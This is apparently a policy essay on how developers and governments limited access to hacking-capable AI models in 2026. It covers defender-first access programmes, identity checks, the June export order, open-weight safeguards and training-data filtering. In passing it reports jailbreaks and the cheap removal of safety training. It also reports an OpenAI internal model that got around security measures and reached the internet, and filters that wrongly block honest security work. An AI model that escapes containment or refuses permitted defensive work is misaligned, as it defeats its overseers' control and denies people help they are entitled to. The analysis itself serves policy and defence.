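SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. In principle, officials could learn of a dangerous ability before the developer releases the model. But if the ability appears the day after a summary is sent, they may wait nearly three months for the next one, which is almost half of a six-month lag. A developer may also decide that a model that makes ordinary break-ins easier poses no catastrophic risk, and leave it out of the summary.

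Neither state's law can do much about downloaded models, because a developer that can't see an attack has nothing to report.

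## Do limits on who may use the strongest models buy time?

A developer that keeps a model behind its own service can decide who uses it. In 2026 the leading American developers gave defenders access first. A few dozen organisations got a head start of up to seven months and a much larger group got a few weeks, but defenders found flaws far faster than anyone fixed them. When the US government tried to limit access by nationality instead, defenders lost access along with everyone else.

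### Letting defenders in first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed this strategy in 2025 as "differential access", which means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than everyone else. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three versions, depending on how dangerous the capability is. Under "Promote Access", a developer spreads a low-risk tool widely and encourages important defenders to use it. Under "Manage Access", it controls who gets a medium-risk capability and puts certain defenders first. Under "Deny by Default", it withholds the most dangerous capabilities from almost everyone, but IAPS would still give some defenders access so they can prepare for attackers who will have something similar later.

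Developers combine several ways of limiting access. They can release a model only to organisations they have picked, or let people apply and loosen the restrictions as applicants prove more about themselves. They can also check identities, use filters to block hacking requests from users they haven't approved, and delay a general release until the filters are good enough.

The simplest way to judge all of these is by the head start they give defenders, set against the cost to those who have to wait:

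*head start = date attackers get the ability − date defenders get it*

Anthropic had roughly three choices when it finished Mythos Preview:

| Choice in April 2026 | Defenders start | Smaller actors start | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with filters that fail | April | April | None |
| Release to chosen defenders | April | November at the latest | Up to 7 months |
| Keep the model in-house and tell nobody | November | November | None |

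Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, in November. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos 5 probably had little effect on that date, although a general release might have made distillation easier. Keeping a model secret also delays defenders for as long as it delays attackers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the option in the middle row. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Besides the credits for using its models, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

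Claude Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the error. Willison (2026), an outside developer, supported the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. At that point, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

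By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

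Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw and rated it serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that the flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include about 175 that only the model had rated. Anthropic sent those unchecked because maintainers asked for them.)

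About 62% of the checked reports described real and serious flaws, so the full 6,202 should include roughly 3,900 such flaws. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 2% of the estimated total.

Some of this shortfall was temporary, because most maintainers were still well within the usual 90 days to release a patch. Anthropic may also have missed patches that came out without a notice. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet.

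Reporting was also slow. If Anthropic sent all 530 reports in the 45 days after the launch, it sent about 12 a day. At that pace, 3,900 reports would take eleven months, longer than the head start. The actual pace was lower because Anthropic had begun reporting flaws before the launch, though it may have sped up later.

Companies did much better with their own code because they didn't have to go through volunteers to patch it. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to anyone, so at least part of the benefit didn't depend on a restricted model.

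The blogger claudenews (2026) reports in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* that by October the partners had verified 129,000 flaws and Anthropic's own scans another 5,500, but points out that verifying a flaw does not fix it. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced free regular scans for open-source projects, and on-site engineers for organisations that run power grids, water systems and transport.

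### How long was the head start?

Anthropic widened access in steps, so the head start depended on when an organisation got in:

| First access | Who | Days until the promised date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and 40 or more others | 211 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 155 at most |
| 21 August | Users of Claude Security | 75 |
| 6 October | Security teams and individuals who pass Anthropic's checks | 29 at most |

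According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet security requirements before it could start. The August step came with a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The later groups got newer models than Mythos Preview, so they may have kept some advantage after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. But an ordinary security team that joined in October had only about four weeks before that release, which is less time than many organisations take to install one patch.

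Seven months is also a high estimate of the launch partners' head start. Lambert thinks the downloadable GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level by early autumn. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on one of AISI's test networks, came out the same spring. If a rival can release an equal model within weeks, Anthropic may gain little time by holding its own back.

Limiting who may use the strongest models probably buys some time, because GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits than the restricted model and was also a closed model with its own safeguards. The head start ends when criminals can use an equally capable model, which may be long after a rival launches one. But criminals need only one company's safeguards to fail. The young man in Addis Ababa got past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so a restriction by one company is much less useful if the others don't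 do something similar.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expected China to have such models in slightly less than a year, if it didn't already. The date Moonshot promised for releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months after Anthropic's forecast, so at least one company had such a model slightly sooner than Anthropic expected.

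R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that finding and patching bugs is a better strategy than rationing access to the best tools. Anthropic rationed access to give people time to patch, so the two aren't really alternatives. But the May figures support R Street's focus on patching. Maintainers had received reports of 455 serious flaws that were still unpatched. They needed more programmers, and without them a longer head start would not have helped.

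### Checking who the user is

Two months before Glasswing, OpenAI began letting vetted users do more with its models than the public could. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme started on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for using its models.

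The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* names two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, presumably after the security terms for teams that defend a network (blue) and teams that play the attacker (red). OpenAI decides what to allow based on the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Approved users of its programming app still have to turn on the looser refusal settings.

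Individuals must show government identification. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Those without one go back to the ordinary version. A physical key is much harder to steal from a distance than a password, so this rule should reduce the trade in stolen logins. The June version of the rules, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, forbids users to share or sell their access, or to test any system without its owner's permission.

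These checks establish who someone is, and perhaps where they work, but not what they will do later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks do make misuse riskier for the user, because the police would have a name to start from.

Anthropic ran a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, alongside Glasswing and merged the two on 6 October. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the merged program's three tiers. "Defense Access" covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply for it. "Red Team Access" covers authorised attacks on a client's systems and is open only to organisations. Glasswing's members moved to the third tier, "Specialized Access". All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, but the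 higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks.

Members must let Anthropic record what they do so it can look for misuse. By 15 December, Defense Access users must also switch to phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. A law firm or hospital with strict confidentiality duties may find the record-keeping hard to accept, though claudenews reports exceptions for some customers.

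Anthropic at first gave access to a small group, while OpenAI preferred wider access with graduated safeguards. By October, Anthropic had moved a long way towards OpenAI's position. Researchers who worked on the 2025 IAPS report wrote in Lawfare that neither company had a concrete plan for using access to improve defences at the organisations that most need them. Anthropic later offered on-site engineers, which partly answers this criticism.

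It is hard to say how many days verified access gains. A vetted team can use a new model fully from the day it joins, while a criminal with an ordinary account runs into the filters. If the filters hold until an open-weight model catches up five months later, the team has had a five-month head start. That shrinks to a week if a criminal gets around the filters in the first week.

### Honest work that filters block

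These filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs that read requests or answers and stop the ones that look like hacking. They used to be lax. In the Addis Ababa case, safeguards flagged fewer than 1% of the sessions. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), by October 2026 they were strict enough to "block most cyber work" on the models the company sells to the public. Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

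False alarms are a large problem because honest users greatly outnumber criminals. As an invented example, suppose a service receives a million security questions, 1,000 of them from criminals. A filter that stops 95% of the criminal questions and 5% of the honest ones would block 950 criminal questions and 49,950 honest ones, so about 98% of the blocked questions would come from honest users. A looser filter that stops 80% of criminal questions and 1% of honest ones would block only 9,990 honest questions, but it would let through 200 criminal questions instead of 50.

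*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the technology company WWT, says that models now refuse tasks defenders need help with, such as analysing malware during an attack, while criminals use open-weight models that refuse nothing. Some attackers have put text into their malware to trigger the refusals. WWT sells security services, but it also gives sensible free advice, telling organisations to apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, preferably before they need them.

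Verification is the developers' main answer to this complaint, and it works for a security company that has time to apply, but not for a school that has just discovered somebody is encrypting its files. One suggestion, from an essay on American national security in War on the Rocks, is emergency admission after a major incident, with access that officials can log and audit. The proposal is meant for federal agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure, but schools would need the same thing.

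The case for strict filters also weakens with time. While only closed models have an ability, a filter can keep it from many criminals. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the filter mostly causes criminals some inconvenience and expense, but it still blocks honest users as before. Developers could therefore relax each filter when open-weight models have the ability it restricts, and keep strict filters for newer abilities. The relaxed filter would still have to stop beginners who can't run a large model themselves.

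### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department tried a much blunter limit, ordering Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence without making a new rule for all companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter mentioned possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*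 also discusses the government's concern that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

American export law had long covered the transfer of sensitive technology, but not the mere use of a model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented and reported worry among developers and their customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when someone in Paris gets an answer from a model running on a computer in America, the model never leaves the country, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has exported anything.

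*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. Although the order was about foreigners, the shutdown also locked out American defenders. The order came ten days after Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into Glasswing, and R Street reports that the company paused the rollout.

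The order made no exception for allies. A briefing note from the Royal Australian Air Force raised the concern that inconsistent controls could deprive the United States and its allies of chances to strengthen their defences before their adversaries catch up. Commerce later authorised release to particular trusted partners, and on 30 June it ended the order, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records. Allies' access may have stayed limited for longer, because the Korean summary says only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October.

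The order shortened the head start over smaller actors rather than extending it. Defenders who depended on these models lost up to 18 of 211 days, about 9%. A criminal who had been misusing Fable 5 could move to another company's model. The order may have made more sense against foreign intelligence services, its stated target, but they too could wait for an open-weight model or use a different American one.

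### Delaying release and training

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which press reports sometimes treated as one. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited its staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.

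Separately, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give the company time to protect its model weights better and make the model's behaviour more reliable, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no incident prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September after an internal model got around security measures and reached the internet.

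Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that this estimate is based on Anthropic continuing its research during the delay, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Continued research can improve the later training run, so the company may fall behind by less than six weeks.

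The estimate is of little use for judging hacking by smaller actors, because the group's model mainly forecasts when AI will automate AI research and then most office work. It doesn't predict when a criminal will be able to download a model comparable to Mythos. The figure also excludes the benefit of better-protected weights, which could be large if the protection prevented even one theft.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept this up throughout a period of very fast AI progress, Lifland expects the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the forecasting model from Lifland's group in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated a 37-day delay to superintelligence,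 meaning AI far beyond human ability. Research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

For smaller actors, the pause in general release matters more than any of this, because it determines whether they can misuse a new model on the day it comes out. Its value depends on whether Anthropic keeps giving new models to vetted defenders during the pause and on how well OpenAI's safeguards work, and outsiders can't yet judge either. If vetted defenders keep getting new models, their head start grows, but if Anthropic holds the models back from everyone, defenders gain nothing they can use. OpenAI's safeguards matter because it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, so a criminal looking for the strongest public model could try to get past them instead.

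### The people left waiting

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. Even if only 200,000 need the tools, about one in a thousand had access. The members came from a minority of the world's countries, although Anthropic says it intends to reach many more.

At first, companies outside the programme could learn little from those inside. The original agreements bound partners to confidentiality, and Anthropic relaxed this only in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Until then, a partner that found a common kind of mistake couldn't freely warn a smaller competitor that had probably made it too.

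The best reply is that people without access still benefit. When Mozilla fixes 271 flaws in Firefox, a shopkeeper in Nairobi whose browser updates itself gets the same protection as a bank in New York. Anthropic chose partners partly for this reason. It estimates that, for most members of the June group, a major attack on that member could affect more than 100 million people. If places are limited, they probably do the most good at such organisations.

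But nobody in Glasswing will check the tax system a local contractor wrote for a small country, or the way a clinic has connected its machines. *The Dual-Use Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that attackers can use one method on many weak targets, while defenders have to work separately in each messy office. So even if AI helps defenders more overall, it may not help the ones most at risk. Free scans for open-source projects reduce this gap a little, but small organisations also need somebody to act on the results. A cheap service that scans and repairs their systems would help them more than access to Mythos.

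### Who should choose?

So far, companies have mostly decided who counts as a defender, and they don't always agree. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Anthropic instantly approved the poster as a security researcher, while OpenAI rejected his application even though he had passed its identity check. He suspects a software error, and support staff told him they couldn't pass the case on. One complaint proves little about the programme as a whole, but it shows why applicants need a way to appeal.

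A company's choices about who gets access also affect its own business. Several of Glasswing's launch partners compete with security firms that weren't on the list, and some compete with Anthropic. Anthropic still had a practical reason to choose the partners itself, because in April nobody else knew the model well enough and waiting for a public body would have used up the head start. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best place for such work.

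In the IAPS paper *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and ask for a federal one. A government could include hospitals and water companies that no developer would think of as customers, and could pay for their staff. It could also require every American developer to follow the same rules, which would deal with the problem of the weakest filter.

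The June order shows how such power can go wrong. Commerce issued it by secret letter, without notice, and against a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants government to be able to block dangerous releases, but through a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland agrees that government should have this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

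## What can be done about models whose weights are published?

Nobody can recall published weights, but developers can publish a less dangerous model, wait before publishing, or keep the weights private. Governments can place obligations on companies that run published models for others. Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it, but it still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks. Most of the other proposals depend on companies or governments that haven't agreed to them.

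### Which safeguards survive publication?

RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 essay from a British defence think tank, separates the refusals that a developer trains into a model from the filters that check requests and answers from outside. The refusals travel with the weights, but the filters don't. What remains depends on who runs the model:

| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's service | Private copy |
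|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Usually | Until somebody removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes | If the host adds them | No |
| Monitoring and account bans | Yes | If the host chooses | No |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | Each host decides | No |
| Gaps in what the model knows | Yes | Yes | Until somebody fills them |

Trained refusals are a weak barrier. RUSI cites the research group Palisade, which removed the safety training from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes for less than a dollar, and from a much larger version in well under an hour.

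The leading open-weight models of 2026 rarely refused hacking tasks, even before anyone modified them. UK AISI said its July tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive work. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and Martin quotes AISI as saying it did not need to modify the model.

The non-profit SaferAI found the same contrast between open and closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose ways past the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can still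 repair their models.

Better refusals would therefore be an easy improvement, but they would mostly hinder beginners who use an unmodified hosted copy and would do little against a group with one competent member.

### The case for publishing

AISI measures the danger of open-weight models, but it also lists their benefits. An organisation can run one on its own machines and send no data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work, and the developer can't change or discontinue that copy. A hospital could search its records system for flaws without telling a foreign company what it found. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost both models overnight, which can't happen to somebody who has a copy of the weights.

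Independent researchers also need weights to study how a model works internally. AISI's own Model Transparency team relies on published weights, and so does much of the research on making open models safer.

Open models help defenders whom closed programmes exclude. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He says developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

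There is also an economic argument against restricting open models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. An essay in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight developers, these users would turn to Chinese models and China's progress would probably not slow. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. The signatories have an interest in the outcome (Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on), but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

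Most of these benefits don't depend on the model being good at attacks, and most would still arrive if developers published the weights six months later. Defence is the difficult exception, because a hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software needs a model with roughly the same skills an attacker would want.

### Do open models make other restrictions pointless?

Uren argued in Lawfare in June 2026 that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. He wrote that ordinary hacking no longer needed a frontier model, and that open models' safeguards were ineffective and easy to remove. He therefore wanted governments to spend less effort on mandatory guardrails and export bans, to tighten security in government and business, and to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

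Uren's evidence was weaker on finding and exploiting flaws, the skill that mattered most. In an independent evaluation he cited, an earlier Kimi model, released in January, was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at this skill. Building exploits was also where Mythos Preview had improved most. When Uren wrote, no open-weight model was known to match Mythos 5. The first one that AISI found to do so came out about four months later, and Glasswing's members could use the time in between. That model also needs more than a desktop computer. RUSI puts the price of the machine needed for its predecessor, Kimi K3, at £220,000–260,000.

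So restricting Mythos was not moot in June, although it had become much less useful by November. Uren's advice on security holds either way.

Nathan Lambert, by contrast, doubts that open models will do exceptional harm. When he reconsidered his position on 30 October, he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new period of instability, and wrote that he isn't a security expert. He explained that his view had been closer to the idea that open models are "providing balance" between attackers and defenders.

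The idea of balance depends on defenders using the models about as well as attackers do. That may be true of Mozilla, but it wasn't true of the schools whose print servers one person attacked in September with a cheap open-weight model. Lambert's broader prediction has also had only an easy test so far. He based it on GLM-5.3, and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for only about a month when AISI reported on it.

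### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer can search the training text for dangerous material and delete it before training begins, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. This gap in the model's knowledge stays in every copy, and there is no trained refusal for someone to remove.

The best evidence on filtering training data comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere trained models of about seven billion parameters with and without text related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, and were more resistant than the unfiltered ones in all but one of the attacks. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text, which weakened some other safeguards, didn't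 restore the knowledge. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general ability.

An important weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Hacking agents normally work this way, reading notices about flaws and looking things up as they go. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 did far better when it had a flaw's public description.

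Knowledge of hacking is also harder to filter out of training data without losing useful skills. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still get a model that writes good essays and programs. But a programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of an attack takes only general programming skill. Filtering all of this out would ruin the model for ordinary work.

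Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the main public example of filtering to limit a model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot filtered the model's practice environments as well as its training text. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than Kimi K3.

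The filtered model failed 19% of the time, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%, but an attacker can try again. If failures were random, an attacker who tried twice with the filtered model would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single attempt with the unfiltered one. Retrying wouldn't help if the filtered model failed because it lacked a particular skill. Moonshot hasn't said which kind of failure was more common.

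This was also a weaker test of filtering than the one in biology. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Unless the company also retrained the original, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already learned from whatever hacking material went into Kimi K3. To find out how much hacking ability filtering can remove, and how much programming ability is lost with it, somebody would have to filter a large model's training data from the start, then test the model on programming and on whole attacks.

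### Safeguards that resist later changes

Some researchers try to train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and rewards it for staying safe, hoping that removing the safeguards will take outsiders so much time and computing power that they give up.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried this for hacking, biology and chemistry in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and reported that the protection withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. But Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that such protection could fail after small changes to the test. Tamirisa and colleagues also tested hacking with multiple-choice questions, and a model that answers these badly may still be able to work its way through a network. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering combined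 with one of these later defences worked better than filtering alone.

A developer's protection has to withstand the most skilled person who tries to remove it, because that person can upload the altered model for everyone else. Suppose 50 capable groups each have an independent 5% chance of breaking the protection. The chance that at least one succeeds is *1 − 0.95^50*, or about 92%. The protection could still delay its removal by some weeks, which helps when a hospital is waiting for a patch.

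### Testing first, and holding some models back

Before publishing, a developer could test how well a model hacks and keep the weights private if it exceeds an agreed threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that how open a model is should depend on its assessed risk, with several options between fully open and fully closed. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers, like everyone else, should be required to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

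The test has to cover what a model could do after someone has altered it. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as good as possible at hacking and found that even this version stayed below the "High" level in its safety rules. In February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it judged high-risk unless it could first reduce the risk. Because gpt-oss passed, these cases don't show whether a company would hold back a valuable model that failed.

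Which models an agreement to hold back weights would cover depends on its threshold. If developers had agreed to hold back any model that completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-machine test network, that would have stopped Kimi K3 in July 2026. A rule based on Zero Energy would have let Kimi K3.1 Pro through, and might first apply to a model in the spring of 2027.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that means the frontier of all models, the rule barely restricts Moonshot, which is several months behind it. Closed models will nearly always be ahead, so Moonshot could keep publishing models that are better and better at hacking without breaking its rule.

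Comparing each new model with the best one already published has a similar problem. If each release is allowed to be 10% better than the last, the fifth could be about 60% better than the starting point, though no single step looked dangerous. A fixed threshold avoids this, but developers would need to revise it as defences improve. A model that passes at release may also fail a year later, when people have built better tools around it.

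### A longer wait before the weights

If developers waited longer than the 11 days Moonshot left between offering its model as a service and publishing the weights, evaluators would have more time to test the model and defenders would have more time to use it. The developer could also watch how people misused the service and change the model before publishing it, or cancel publication if something went badly wrong.

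OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months because it feared people would use the largest to produce disinformation. It reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time. Other researchers built and published a model of similar size before the nine months were over, so the staged release delayed public access to such a model by less than that. More recently, xAI published the weights of an older Grok model about a year after launching it as a service. If developers published only their previous generation of models, researchers and small firms would still have useful models, but publishing would do less to win users from better-known rivals, which is one reason developers do it.

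One company's patience helps only until another company publishes something as good:

*date anyone can download the ability = the earliest of (date a developer reaches it + time that developer waits)*

Suppose three developers reach the same level of hacking ability in October, December and January. If the first and third wait six months before publishing their weights but the second publishes immediately, criminals get the ability in December, two months after it first existed. A six-month delay would therefore need agreement among at least the few companies near the front, most of which are fierce competitors.

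### Duties on hosts and on firms that rent out computers

Most people who use a very large open model don't run it themselves. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3, Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering it through one marketplace. Those companies see their customers' requests and can refuse them.

At present they have no duty to look. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent hosts and found none that described a compulsory filter on every request and answer. Some offered filters that customers could switch on. A criminal can simply choose a host without one. (The review covered only what the companies publish, so some may do more in private.)

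Tools for filtering misuse already exist. In the summer of 2026 Mistral published Shieldstral, a small filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A government could require hosts to run such a filter on the most capable models, check who their larger customers are and keep records for a limited time. Like the developers of closed models, it would have difficulty telling honest security work from crime, because the two look alike. Truth on the Market opposes export controls but says that companies that provide access are often in the best position to act against misuse.

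A small gang would save a lot by using a model through a host instead of running a private copy. RUSI estimates that renting a machine for Kimi K3 costs £31,000–34,000 a month, or about $42,000 at $1.30 to the pound. Through a host, that would pay for about 300 successful attacks on AISI's easier test network, at roughly $140 per success including failed runs. Rules for hosts would therefore push some gangs towards smaller models or force them to spend more. Large gangs could still afford the machine, and any gang could look for a host in a country without such rules.

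Sites that distribute the files have less control. They can delete versions advertised as free of safeguards, which makes those versions harder for beginners to find. But people can share the files directly, and a site can't tell what a downloader plans to do.

Developers could also make the use of filters a licence condition for companies that host their models. Kimi K3's licence already requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Willison, and such an agreement could include this condition. It would bind established hosts that worry about lawsuits, but criminals who already break hacking laws would ignore it.

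Governments have paid more attention to companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to WDBO's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Such measures may slow a Chinese company that needs thousands of chips to train a model. They do little to help spot a criminal running a finished model, because Kimi K3 needs only eight of the latest chips, and an order that size looks like any small software firm's.

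### Criminal law and police powers

Breaking into computers is already a crime almost everywhere, with or without AI. Some countries also punish people who supply the tools. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. This offence fits someone who sells a model retrained for ransomware better than it fits Moonshot, whose model mostly writes ordinary software.

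The harder problem for police is getting evidence. If a suspect uses Claude, one company has the account details and the conversations. If he uses a hosted open model, the host may have logs, but police have to find out which of many hosts he used. If he runs a private copy, the only evidence is on his own machine or on a rented one that he may already have wiped.

RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply before criminal use of these models becomes routine. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets police and intelligence agencies intercept communications or hack a suspect's devices under a warrant, and it puts duties on telecommunications operators. Parliament passed it before companies sold access to capable language models. Lawyers might argue about whether a company that only runs models is a telecommunications operator, and whether a question to a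 model counts as a communication. It would be better to settle these questions before an urgent case arises.

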